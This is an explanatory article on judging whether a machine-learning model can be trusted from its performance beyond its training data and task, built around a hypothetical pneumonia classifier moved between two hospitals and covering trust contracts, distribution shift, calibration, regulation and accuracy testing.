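# Judging whether a model can be trusted from its performance outside its training data and training task

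## What it means to trust a model to do something

A machine-learning model is a function whose settings an algorithm has adjusted to fit a body of examples. It takes an input, such as an image or a piece of text, and returns an output, such as a probability or the next word. People usually train a model on one set of data for one task, then rely on it for other data and often for other tasks. For example, a hospital might buy a diagnostic model that another hospital built from its own patients' data, or a law firm might ask a language model trained largely to predict text to summarize a lease. Someone then has to judge whether the model's record is enough reason to depend on it.

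Suppose Hospital A has trained a classifier that estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray, and the classifier performs well there. Hospital B is considering using it and wants to know how much of that performance will carry over to its own patients and scanners.

### Training, held-out data and loss

Training needs examples paired with the right answer, in this case X-rays with a doctor's diagnosis. It also needs a loss, a number that measures how bad an output is, given the right answer. Classifiers commonly use log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If a patient has pneumonia, the loss is about 0.11 for an output of 0.9, 0.69 for an output of 0.5 and 2.30 for an output of 0.1. The training algorithm changes the settings step by step to reduce the average loss over the examples. Language-model training starts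 from the same loss, with the next word or fragment of a word as the correct answer.

A low average on the training examples proves little, because a flexible model can fit the quirks of those particular patients. Engineers therefore keep some examples back, the held-out data, and compute the average loss on them after training. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, set out the standard reasoning in terms of two averages. The empirical risk of a model f is its average loss over a sample of n examples:

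R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The true risk, R_true(f), is the expected loss over the distribution the sample is drawn from. If the examples are drawn independently from that distribution, the empirical risk approaches the true risk as the number of examples grows.

The training distribution is the source of the training examples. For the classifier, it is the mix of patients, scanners and diagnostic habits at hospital A when it collected the images. The training task is the quantity that training improved, in this case log loss. Held-out patients are new to the model, but they still come from the training distribution.

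### Trust, contracts and warrant

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) begins its account of trust with risk. A person trusts a model only if she accepts being vulnerable to what it does, meaning that she thinks a bad outcome is possible and doesn't want it. A radiologist trusts an X-ray classifier if she uses its output to decide which images can wait until morning, but not if she reads every image herself and looks at the output afterwards out of curiosity, however much she admires the classifier.

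They also hold that all trust in AI is trust in some contract, meaning a belief that the model will stick to a particular behavior in a particular context. The contract can concern privacy or equal treatment, for instance, as well as correct answers. To show why it must be explicit, they consider a yes/no classifier with 50 percent accuracy, no better than coin flips. Suppose it is used on patients, half of them adults and half children, and is right about nearly all the adults and wrong about nearly all the children. Anyone who knows this can sensibly trust it with adults, despite its overall accuracy. (Their own illustration is a credit-scoring model that does better on some groups.) Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, turns the idea into a formal trust contract, with a data distribution, a set of measured tasks and a rule for passing.

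A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. Trust is an attitude of the user, who may trust an untrustworthy model or distrust a trustworthy one. Jacovi and colleagues want trust to be warranted, which they define by what causes it. Suppose that a user trusts a model because its interface looks polished. Polish and good predictions tend to go together, since a large budget pays for both. But if someone made the predictions worse without changing the interface, the user would trust the model just as much, so the trust is unwarranted. If the user's trust comes from the model's performance, worse predictions would lower it, so the trust is warranted. Jacovi and colleagues accept the odd consequence that a model may keep the contract even when the user's trust in it is unwarranted.

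The definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust the model, change its real ability (by handicapping it, say, or replacing it with an oracle), and measure their trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust is warranted. Jacovi and colleagues admit that methods for checking this are underdeveloped.

The wording of a language model's answer can raise users' trust, much as a polished interface can. Smyth and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers even when the added length did not improve accuracy, so some of that confidence evidently did not come from the model's ability. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a user study of an AI system for literature reviews, 22 of 63 participants said they would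 accept the system's summaries and reports without checking them further. They had used it only briefly, and none had completed a full review. Questionnaire answers are weaker evidence than observed behavior, but a short session gives people little chance to see a system's errors, so the system's ability can hardly have caused much of this trust.

Warranted trust in a model can be intrinsic or extrinsic. Trust is intrinsic when the user understands how the model actually reaches its output and that process matches her prior view of how the output should be reached. Trust is extrinsic when it is based on the model's behavior. For example, a patient might trust one doctor intrinsically because she cites respectable studies for her claims, and another extrinsically because he has a long record of correct diagnoses. Test results can support only extrinsic trust, and only to the extent that the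 test itself is trustworthy.

Some people question whether "trust" is the right word here. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review, describes a continuing discussion among philosophers about whether the concept applies to AI. Jacovi and colleagues keep the word because people attribute intentions to AI systems. Shen objects to that attribution and argues that a model is a deterministic function, and therefore a tool, and that only its ability and predictability matter. This disagreement matters less than it seems to when judging a model by its performance, because both accounts depend on whether the model can keep a contract. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), AI regulations widely endorse the commitment-based view.

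A manager at hospital B trusts the classifier because of its held-out score at hospital A. Her trust depends on the model's ability, since a worse model would have scored lower and she would have trusted it less. But if a defect spoiled the output only on images from B's scanners, neither A's score nor her trust would change. Read literally, Jacovi's definition may still count her trust as warranted, because it requires only that some possible change in the model's ability would change the trust. Hospital B's patients need her trust to depend on the classifier's ability on their own images.

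### Out-of-distribution and out-of-task

Data are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a source other than the training distribution. Hospital B's X-rays are OOD for a classifier trained on Hospital A's, even if both hospitals evaluate it by log loss.

Shen calls a test out-of-task (OOT) when it measures a property of the model's behavior other than performance on the training task. For example, Hospital A could use the same data from its own patients to check whether the classifier misses pneumonia as often in women as in men. A model can do well on the training task without doing well on such a property. Suppose that nine-tenths of the examples come from one group, and that training lowers the average loss in that group by 0.02 but raises it by 0.10 in the remaining tenth. The overall average loss, which training is meant to reduce, still falls by 0.008, even though the model has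 become worse for the smaller group.

Both can change at once. Suppose hospital B wants to know whether the classifier misses pneumonia equally often in its own female and male patients. Hospital A's held-out loss measures a different quantity, on different patients. Shen points out that contracts commonly involve both changes, although machine-learning researchers usually study them separately.

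How far a test lies from the training task is a matter of degree. For a model trained to minimize log loss, a test of accuracy is closer to the training task than a test of whether miss rates are equal across groups. For a language model trained to predict the next word, nearly everything a user cares about is out-of-task, including whether a summary is faithful to the document. Developers add later stages of training with other objectives, which bring some of these properties closer to the training task, but those objectives rarely match exactly what a user trusts the model to do. The training distribution is also hard to pin down, because a user seldom knows all the text the model was trained on.

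### Kinds of shift

Write X for the input and Y for the correct answer. A change of source can alter different parts of the relation between them.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, P(X) | The chance of each answer for a given input, P(Y given X) | A different scanner produces darker images |
| Label shift | How common each answer is, P(Y) | What the inputs look like for each answer, P(X given Y) | Pneumonia is more common among B's patients |
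| Semantic shift | The range of correct answers | Nothing in particular | Someone uploads an X-ray of a knee |

Tamang and colleagues illustrate covariate shift with a picture of a dog in a raincoat, given to a classifier trained on pictures of dogs on grass. The right answer is still "dog". They illustrate semantic shift with a fox, shown to a classifier that can only answer "dog" or "cat". *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a food classifier that receives a selfie. The classifier should reject the picture because no dish is the correct answer.

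Label shift is less intuitive because the correct probability of a diagnosis for a given image changes even though the images for each diagnosis look the same as before. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia classifier trained on data in which 0.1 percent of patients are ill. In January it flags 5 percent of patients, and they suspect that the real rate is even higher. For simplicity, assume that the rate is exactly 5 percent and that a certain shadow on the lung is 20 times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it (a number invented for the calculation). By Bayes' rule, the shadow multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 20. A patient with the shadow therefore has about a 2 percent chance of pneumonia when the base rate is 0.1 percent, and about a 51 percent chance when it is 5 percent.

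Papers on this subject use the same names for different kinds of shift. Yang and colleagues use "semantic (label) shift" for the arrival of new classes, which is not what Lipton and colleagues mean by label shift. Tamang and colleagues formally define semantic shift as any change in P(Y given X). Their definition also covers cases with no new class, such as what *Causality matters in medical imaging* calls annotation shift, where two centers would label the same image differently. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, define label shift, or prevalence shift, as a change in P(Y) that preserves P(Y given X). As the calculation above shows, that formula cannot describe Lipton's case. The paper's experiments, however, resample patients by diagnosis, which fits Lipton's definition, and that definition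 is more useful for disease rates.

Real hospitals can differ in several of these respects at once, and the right correction depends on the combination. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that correcting for changed disease rates may make a model's probabilities much worse when what actually changed is the scanner.

### Calibration and AUROC

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed rates. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident. Likewise, if a classifier returns the probability of one disease, a fifth of the patients with an output of 0.2 should have it.

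AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose two ill patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy patients score 0.6 and 0.1. The ill patient has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of an ill and a healthy patient, so the AUROC is 0.75.

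Dividing all four scores by 100 leaves the AUROC at 0.75 but makes the probabilities absurdly low. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about a real model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Its developers built it using data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. On 894 women from a later study, it had an AUROC of 0.91, but there were 23 percent more malignant tumors than its probabilities implied.

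Pure label shift can also worsen calibration without changing AUROC. AUROC compares a random ill patient with a random healthy one, so it doesn't depend on the proportion of patients who are ill. But a classifier perfectly calibrated at the August base rate would still give a 2 percent probability to January patients of whom about half are ill. Hospital B would miss this problem if it checked only the AUROC on its own patients.

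### What a held-out score supports

A held-out score averages one quantity over data from one source. Imagine two classifiers with the same held-out loss at hospital A. One responds to cloudy areas in the lungs, and the other responds to a small mark that A's portable scanner leaves in the corner of each image. Hospital A uses this scanner for its sickest patients, so the mark is predictive. It is as predictive in the held-out images as in the training images, so the score can't distinguish the two classifiers. Hospital B's scanners leave no mark, so the second classifier has no basis for its predictions there.

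The same holds for a change of task. Two classifiers can have equal average loss on A's patients even if only one of them spreads its misses evenly between women and men.

A larger held-out set from hospital A would give a more precise estimate of the classifier's loss there, but it would not show how well the classifier works at hospital B. Supporting a claim about B's patients, or about miss rates in women and men, requires measuring those things directly or defending a specific assumption about what stays the same, such as the fixed P(X given Y) of label shift.

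## Writing the trust contract

To test the claim that "the classifier works well at hospital B", the manager there has to decide which patients it covers, what counts as working well and how much error she will accept. Shen expresses these decisions mathematically as a trust contract, and uses it to define how strongly a person's evidence supports trusting a model.

### The parts of a contract

Shen's function f is the whole AI system, including any program that prepares the model's input or processes its output. If hospital B's system reports pneumonia whenever the model's probability exceeds a cut-off, the cut-off is part of f, and changing it produces a different f with a different record. Shen also treats f as deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. A language model's output is usually partly random, but the randomness depends on a starting number, the random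 seed, which can be treated as part of the input.

A task, in his sense, is any computable function that measures a property of f's behavior by running f on some data. Average log loss is a task, and so is accuracy, or the difference between two groups' error rates. A trust contract C has three parts:

C = (P_con(X), {Tⁱ_con}, S_con)

The contract distribution P_con(X) is the distribution of inputs for which someone will rely on the model f. The contract tasks are {Tⁱ_con}, numbered by i. The success function S_con takes f's performance on those tasks and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure.

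The trust score is the probability of a pass, given what a person knows about the model's behavior:

P(S_con(f, {Tⁱ_con}, P_con(X)) = 1 | behavior certificates)

A trust score of 0.7 for a contract that requires 90 percent accuracy means there is a 70 percent chance that the accuracy is at least 90 percent, not that 70 percent of the answers are right. Shen calls the score a subjective likelihood, so two people with different evidence can give the same model different scores without either making a mistake.

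For convenience, Shen lets the success function work on either the contract distribution or a sample from it, but the choice can change the verdict. Suppose a contract requires 90 percent accuracy. A system whose true accuracy is 89 percent fails if the contract is about the distribution. If the contract is about a sample of 200 randomly chosen images, the same system will pass more than a third of the time, by getting at least 180 right. Hospital B cares about all the patients it will see, so its contract should concern the distribution, with any sample serving as evidence.

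### Hospital B's contract

Hospital B writes the contract below. Its numbers are invented, as is the classifier's held-out accuracy at hospital A, which is 94 percent.

| Part | What hospital B writes | Relation to training |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Chest X-rays of adults at hospital B | Out-of-distribution, since the training images came from hospital A |
| First task | Accuracy: the share of images the system gets right | Out-of-task, but close to the log loss that training reduced |
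| Second task | The miss rate for women minus the miss rate for men, where the miss rate is the share of pneumonia patients whom the system reports as free of it | Out-of-task, and much further from log loss |
| Success function | Pass if accuracy is at least 90 percent and the difference is at most 5 percentage points | Training had no pass mark |

The 94 percent concerns only the first task, and it comes from different patients.

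A system that classifies 93 percent of the images correctly but misses 14 percent of the women with pneumonia and 8 percent of the men with it would fail, because the difference is 6 points. It would pass if the two miss rates were swapped, because the contract only limits how far the women's rate can exceed the men's. A hospital that objects equally to a higher miss rate for men would have to limit the absolute difference.

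A worse gap is that the formula can pass a useless system. If fewer than one in ten of the X-rays show pneumonia, a system that always answers "no pneumonia" is more than 90 percent accurate. It misses every ill woman and every ill man, so the difference between the miss rates is zero, and it passes. Jacovi and colleagues consider an evaluation trustworthy only if a positive result implies that the model can keep the contract and a negative result implies that it can't. The formula fails the first requirement, because it would pass a system that nobody at the hospital would accept. A real hospital should close the gap by adding a ceiling on the overall miss rate, which this example omits for simplicity.

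Shen's notation includes only the inputs X, but both tasks also need the correct diagnosis for each image. The hospital should therefore name the source of those diagnoses in the contract, such as the agreement of two radiologists or the patient's later medical record. If B's radiologists diagnose pneumonia more readily than A's did, the measured accuracy will depend partly on that difference.

### Why every question becomes OOD or OOT

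Shen claims that every question of whether a person can trust an AI is a question about its out-of-distribution (OOD) or out-of-task (OOT) performance. Trust between people depends on ability, predictability, benevolence and integrity. Because Shen regards an AI as a tool, he keeps only ability and predictability, which are both matters of behavior. Any computable property of behavior is a task on some data. If the contract's data come from the training distribution and its tasks match the training task, an ordinary held-out score is enough to answer the question. Otherwise the question is about OOD performance, OOT performance or both.

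Much of this is true by definition, because Shen lets "task" cover any computable property of behavior. The claim is still useful because anyone uneasy about the classifier has to say whether she is worried about certain patients or a certain property, and in either case the hospital knows what to measure.

However, people also want things from an AI system that are not properties of f. For example, the European Commission's ethics guidelines, which Jacovi and colleagues suggest as a source of contracts, include redress for people the system harms. Two hospitals could run the same f, but only one might have a complaints procedure. Shen discusses such matters separately, as trust between the people who build or deploy an AI and the people who use it, so his claim is best read as covering contracts about behavior. Hospital B also needs other promises from the supplier and its own staff.

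### Estimation and inference

A trust score can come from estimation or inference. In estimation, someone draws independent samples from the contract distribution, runs the model on them and directly measures its performance on the contract tasks. For example, Hospital B could pick several hundred of its recent adult X-rays at random, ask radiologists to diagnose them and compare their diagnoses with the model's. In inference, someone reasons about the contract from surrogate data, such as A's held-out images or a public collection of X-rays from other hospitals.

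Shen prefers estimation whenever the tasks are well defined and contract data are available. Ordinary statistics are enough to generalize from a random sample to its source, but inference also needs a premise that connects the surrogate to the contract. To infer at least 90 percent at hospital B from 94 percent at hospital A, the manager has to assume that performance drops by no more than four points, and she can't check that assumption by testing more of A's images. Shen also recommends starting out pessimistic about any model's abilities, because models often learn shortcuts that work in training and fail elsewhere, such as relying on the mark from A's portable scanner.

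With plenty of contract data, he would go further and train the model on the contract's data and tasks, keeping some examples back for the test. For hospital B, this would mean training the classifier further on B's X-rays, so they would no longer be out-of-distribution. With little contract data, he would train on surrogate data and use the contract data for testing, which would widen the error bars.

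Hospital B can estimate the classifier's performance only from past patients, but it will use the classifier on future ones. Even with a perfect random sample, the hospital must assume that the patients and scanners will stay much the same. Jacovi and colleagues list this among the conditions for trusting a test. Performance on the second contract task is also harder to estimate than on the first, because only patients with pneumonia count towards it. If the sample included 20 women with pneumonia, one more missed case would raise their miss rate by 5 percentage points, which is the contract's whole allowance.

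Sometimes users have to infer how a model will perform because they can't measure it on their own tasks. A hospital that has not yet opened has no X-rays to sample, and some users can't yet define the tasks. The quality of the inference then depends on the evidence used to make it.

### Behavior certificates

Shen uses the term "behavior certificate" for a piece of that evidence paired with the conclusion it supports about the model's behavior. A certificate is interactive if it comes from running the finished model on new data or tasks, and non-interactive if it rests only on how the developers designed and trained the model. Shen counts an ordinary held-out score as non-interactive because the held-out data were already available during training. The examples in this table are his, slightly simplified.

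| Evidence | Conclusion | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The held-out loss is 1.2 | The expected loss on the training distribution is 1.2 | Non-interactive |
| The model's design ignores the order of the parts of its input | Shuffling the parts never changes the output | Non-interactive |
| The training method kept the worst-case loss at 1.6 for distributions within a set distance of the training distribution | The loss will be at most 1.6 on any of those distributions | Non-interactive |
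| The loss is 2.1 on a surrogate data set | The expected loss on the source of that data set is 2.1 | Interactive |
| The model gets a training image right but gets a rotated copy wrong | It will probably get other rotated images wrong | Interactive |

The guarantee about worst-case loss would help hospital B only if B's patients lay within the stated distance of A's, and someone would have to establish that separately.

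Shen grades certificates from 1 to 5 on correctness, relevance and understandability. Correctness is how well the conclusion follows from the evidence. Relevance is how closely the certificate's data and task match the contract. Understandability is how easily people can grasp the evidence, the conclusion and the reasoning that connects them. He estimates that a certificate with a mathematical proof might get 5 for correctness but only 1 or 2 for relevance and for understandability to laypeople, while one with a held-out score might get 4 on all three.

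Shen gives these grades as illustrations, without a procedure for assigning them or combining them into a trust score, so two careful people could grade the same certificate differently. The criteria do help diagnose a mistake that he says was common with early medical models, which was to treat good performance at one hospital as evidence of good performance at another. The certificate "accuracy is 94 percent on hospital A's held-out patients, so it will be at least 90 percent at hospital B" is highly relevant to hospital B's contract, but its correctness is poor because the conclusion doesn't follow. Narrowing the conclusion to A's patients fixes the correctness but loses much of the relevance, so a certificate needs evidence from B's own patients to score well on both.

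Anyone who can run the model as often as they like can form interactive certificates without knowing how it works inside, and Shen thinks this is enough for judging trust.

### Contracts in medicine, law and aviation

Several fields have working documents that serve part of the purpose of Shen's formal contract. *A Dempster-Shafer approach to trustworthy AI* (Fidon, Aertsen and colleagues, 2022) gives contracts for software that labels the tissue type of each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) in a fetal brain MRI scan. One contract forbids labeling voxels as white matter in certain parts of the brain. Another requires unusually bright voxels to be labeled as cerebrospinal fluid. A computer can check such rules on every scan without needing the correct labels, and the paper's system uses them to override the model.

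The system first mixes the main model's probabilities, with weight 1 − ε, with those of a less precise but more robust fallback method, with a small weight ε. In the simplest case, it then sets the probability of any forbidden tissue to zero and rescales the others to add up to 1. Suppose the main model gives white matter a probability of 1 at a voxel where the contract forbids it, and the fallback gives 0.2 to white matter, 0.7 to cerebellum and 0.1 to fluid (invented numbers). Removing white matter leaves only the fallback's probabilities for cerebellum and fluid, which rescale to 0.875 and 0.125 however small ε is. If the main model had given a moderate probability to a permitted tissue, that would have outweighed the fallback. The method made four different main models more robust on 540 scans from 13 centers.

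A contract that software can enforce this way holds on every scan, not only on average. But it guarantees much less than accuracy. Fidon and colleagues give the example of a rule that the heart must appear on the left in a chest scan. A program can satisfy the rule and still draw the heart badly, and the rule needs an exception for people whose heart is on the right. Hospital B can't enforce its contract this way, because no simple rule can determine from an X-ray whether the diagnosis is correct.

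Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, specifies who produces and checks the evidence and what can happen after a breach, neither of which Shen's contract covers. He proposes that a clinical AI system come with three promises: its stated probabilities will match outcomes, it will work consistently across relevant groups of patients within a declared scope, and it will signal doubt about unfamiliar inputs. For each promise, the developer produces the evidence, and the health system's governance team and clinical safety officer verify it once a year and after any update or change in the patients. A breach can lead to recalibration, exclusion of a group from the declared scope, or suspension.

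Kelly concedes that many of the metrics have no accepted threshold, so he defines a breach as a material deviation from the model's validated performance at deployment. A model that starts out mediocre and stays that way never breaches this rule, though it could fall below hospital B's fixed threshold of 90 percent. He illustrates the scheme with a model built on data from 1,068 patients to screen referrals to an online mental health service in Denmark. He reports no trial of whether such contracts improve decisions.

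In the European Union, the AI Act will require something similar for AI systems it classes as high-risk. In Kelly's summary, Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and providers must declare and test their accuracy metrics and levels. Article 10 requires the training and test data to be sufficiently relevant and representative for the system's intended purpose. The intended purpose thus serves as Shen's contract distribution and partly as his tasks, and the declared accuracy resembles a pass mark. But the provider states the purpose and declares the accuracy, so if the purpose is as broad as "chest X-rays of adults", hospital B still needs its own contract for its own patients.

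Regulators cannot yet enforce these duties. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that they can enforce an EU law's obligations only once those obligations apply, which can be later than the date the law enters into force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the dates for these duties. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, including medical devices. A pneumonia classifier sold as a medical device would fall under the later date. If it is on the market by then, the Act will cover it only after a significant design change, although a separate rule applies to systems for public authorities. Hospital B therefore can't rely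 on Article 15 for its evidence.

Aviation engineers put most of their effort into the first part of the contract. They write an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which the AI component is meant to work. For a system that recognizes runways from a camera image, these might include the light, the visibility and the runway type. Stefani and colleagues (2026) report that European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidelines require applicants for certification to show that the domain is complete. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more detailed specifications, which it presents as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems.

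An operational design domain is a list of conditions, whereas Shen's P_con(X) is a distribution, which includes how often each kind of input occurs. A rare condition has little effect on an average over the distribution, but a list makes it possible to set a separate requirement for that condition. Hospital B could list its scanners, including a portable one that it seldom uses, and require a minimum accuracy on each. Such a list is hard to draw up. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA's framework offers only limited guidance on how to define the domain and trace it down to the neural network inside the system.

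### Values that resist computation

Shen's tasks have to be computable, and much of what people want from an AI is hard to compute. He acknowledges that ethical principles are a difficult case, and that this has led some researchers to favor interpretability, the study of how a model works inside. He replies that people should work on stating what they want in quantifiable terms, because overcoming this difficulty is crucial for trusting AI at all.

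Fairness shows how hard that is. Shen acknowledges that there are dozens of ways to quantify it, and that some contradict each other. Suppose that 20 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women who come for an X-ray have pneumonia. A perfect classifier has a miss rate of zero in both groups, so it is fair by the measure in hospital B's contract. But it reports pneumonia twice as often in men, so it is unfair by demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive results. A classifier can satisfy demographic parity here only by making mistakes, either missing pneumonia in some men or reporting it in some healthy women. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that no single measure captures the social requirement of fairness and that no solution can satisfy every measure.

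Equal miss rates seem the better choice for a diagnostic tool, but that choice and the 5-point allowance are both ethical judgments about what patients are owed. The hospital has to make these judgments itself, and writing them into the contract lets a patient group or an ethics committee see them and object to the allowance.

A value also doesn't have to reduce to a formula to count as a task in practice. Suppose a hospital wants a language model to write to patients respectfully. Nobody can define respect in code, but a panel of patients could rate a random sample of letters, and the contract could require that most of the panel find 95 percent of them acceptable. This stretches Shen's definition, since the panel's judgment is not a computation. But accuracy on X-rays already depends on the judgment of radiologists, who supply the correct answers. The objection is more serious when people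 can't recognize a violation when they see it, or when they disagree about it so deeply that a panel's average means little.

Shen's reply doesn't show that every value can eventually be measured, and he concedes that interpretability has an advantage here, because someone who understands how a model works may conclude that it is unfair before she can say which definition of fairness it violates. He still thinks the responsible order is to define the contract before building a model to meet it. Hospital B can't follow that order because its classifier already exists. There, an unexplained worry from a radiologist who knows the system would be a good reason to add a task to the contract.

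### Models without a single purpose

A pneumonia classifier has one task, so the scope of its contract is easy to define. People use a general-purpose language model for tasks that its developers never listed, and no single distribution or set of tasks covers all of these uses.

One answer is to write a separate contract for each use. Jacovi and colleagues argue that broad trust in an AI is made up of many contracts, each needing its own kind of evaluation. They quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who trusts his word processor with simple documents and confidently expects it to crash on long ones. The law firm that wants summaries of leases likewise doesn't have to settle whether the language model is trustworthy in general. It could specify the commercial leases it handles as the data. For the tasks, it could set a minimum share of summaries that must give the rent and renewal date correctly,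 and a maximum share that may mention a clause the lease doesn't contain. A pass would justify using the model for those leases, but wills or employment contracts would need their own tests.

This works for the firm but less well for the developer, who would need a contract for every use a customer might find. It also fails when the user doesn't know in advance what she will ask. The EU duties that Legal 500 lists for providers of general-purpose models don't include reaching a level of accuracy on a named task. Providers must instead maintain technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Kelly, too, finds his promises most relevant to models that predict classes and says only that they might apply to language models in the future. For now, the organization that chooses the use is in the best position to write the contract, and evidence that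 a model can be trusted in one use supports trusting it in another only by inference.

### Whether trust is the right concept

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, doubt that anyone should aim for trustworthy AI. On some philosophical accounts, trusting someone means presuming that she is motivated partly by goodwill, or entering a relation in which trust encourages trust in return. Present AI systems are capable of neither goodwill nor such a relation, so the aim would be incoherent. The philosopher Thi Nguyen instead describes trust as an unquestioning attitude, like that of a climber who stops thinking about the rope. People can trust tools in this sense, but Rathkopf and Heinrichs consider it irresponsible to trust AI systems this way.

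A contract avoids both difficulties because it requires no goodwill from the model, and writing one is a way of questioning the model. Hospital B's contract would mean the same if it said "rely on" instead of "trust". The word "trust" does some harm if staff treat a passing result as permission to stop checking, which is a good reason to show the system's users the contract's limits.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs have a second argument against the reply that "trustworthy" just means measurably reliable. They argue that counting errors leaves out what the errors are like. Suppose an oncologist who gets 950 out of 1,000 judgments right and an AI system that gets 990 right disagree about whether a patient can have chemotherapy. If reliability were all that mattered, the AI's judgment would be better justified. But a machine-learning model can make strange errors that no competent person would make.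 In a famous example, researchers made tiny changes to a photograph of a panda, and an image classifier labeled it a gibbon with 99 percent confidence. People know roughly how human experts go wrong and can guard against it, but they have much less idea of what to expect from a model.

This is a fair criticism of hospital B's contract, in which every wrong answer counts the same towards accuracy. Missing a shadow that two radiologists argued about lowers accuracy as much as missing a case that any medical student would have caught. The hospital could add a task for the second kind of error, such as missing no case that three radiologists all call obvious. That would cover the strange errors that someone has thought of, but Rathkopf and Heinrichs expect others that nobody could have anticipated. They recommend compensating people for the harm these cause without first having to find someone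 to blame.

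## Measuring performance on data unlike the training data

Hospital B's contract requires 90 percent accuracy on its own adult X-rays, but the manager only knows that the classifier reached 94 percent at hospital A. If radiologists can supply the correct diagnoses for a sample of B's images, the hospital can measure the accuracy directly. The main difficulties are choosing the sample and working out how much the result proves.

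### Running the test

The hospital first chooses which difference from the training data to test. Under the contract, the main difference is the new site, but a test can also cover a later date, a subgroup of patients or an artificial corruption of the images. Tamang and colleagues illustrate why dates matter with a model that predicts electricity demand from past usage, temperature and humidity, and fails as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads. Hospital B could compare the classifier's accuracy on X-rays from three years ago and from last month. Lower accuracy on the recent X-rays would suggest that the classifier may also be less accurate on next year's patients.

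Corruptions are the easiest to test, because the hospital can add blur or noise to images it has already labeled. But a good result on them is weak evidence of how a model will handle real changes. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier findings that models can do well on corrupted images and still do badly on a data set from another source.

The sample should be random. If the hospital used only images with a confirmed diagnosis on file, it would probably get too many very ill patients, because they have more follow-up tests. The radiologists should make their diagnoses without seeing the classifier's output, which might sway them. The supplier shouldn't see the images before the test, because if it trained the classifier on them, the score wouldn't measure performance on new images.

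Suppose hospital B labels 400 images and the classifier gets 364 right (all numbers in this example are invented). That is 91 percent, 3 points below its accuracy at hospital A and 1 point above the 90 percent floor. The 95 percent confidence interval, by Wilson's method for proportions, is about 88 to 93 percent. (If many hospitals ran such tests, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true accuracy.) Because the interval extends below 90 percent, the test doesn't establish that the classifier meets the floor. A classifier with a true accuracy of 89 percent would get 364 or more right in about one such test in nine.

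More labels would narrow the interval. In a large sample it extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the observed accuracy p, and the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. If the observed accuracy stays at 91 percent, the interval can extend only 0.01 downwards before it crosses the floor, so the number of labels needed is

n = 1.96² × 0.91 × 0.09 / 0.01² ≈ 3,150

Even that many labels might not be enough. If the true accuracy is exactly 91 percent, the observed accuracy will be lower about half the time, and the interval will then extend below the floor. The number of labels needed depends heavily on how far the accuracy is above the floor. If the classifier had scored 94 percent at hospital B as well, a little over 200 labels would have been enough.

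The hospital should also report the accuracy for the worst group of patients or images, such as those from one scanner, because an average can hide a serious failure. Results for small groups are very uncertain. If the classifier is right on 34 of 40 images, its accuracy is 85 percent, but the interval runs from about 71 to 93 percent. The lowest of several uncertain figures also tends to be too low. If the hospital divides its 400 images into ten equal groups and the true accuracy is 91 percent in every one, the worst group will still typically show about 84 percent. The hospital should therefore choose the groups before seeing the results, and retest the classifier on new images from any group where it seems to do badly.

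### What the drop measures

A drop of 3 points might occur because B's patients are harder to diagnose, rather than because the change of hospital hurt the classifier. Koh and colleagues give the example of software that finds the heads of wheat plants in photographs. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat is harder for any model, including one trained there. Comparing a European score with a North American one therefore mixes the effect of unfamiliar data with that of difficult data.

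To address this, they keep the test images fixed and change the training data. Ideally they would train one model on the old source and another on the new source, then test both on the new source. They rarely had enough data for that, so where they could, they trained the comparison model on a mixture of the two. On the wheat images, the mixed model scored 63.3 percent and the model trained without the new regions scored 49.6 percent, so they estimate that the shift lowers the score by about 14 points.

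Under the contract, the classifier only has to reach 90 percent, whatever caused the drop. But what the hospital should do depends on the cause. If a classifier trained partly on B's images also got 91 percent, more training on B's images would probably not help much.

### Test sets built from ImageNet

Researchers have run many tests like this on image classifiers, often starting from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. By 2019 they had been comparing models on the same ImageNet test photographs for nearly a decade. One worry was that they had gradually adapted their models to those particular photographs.

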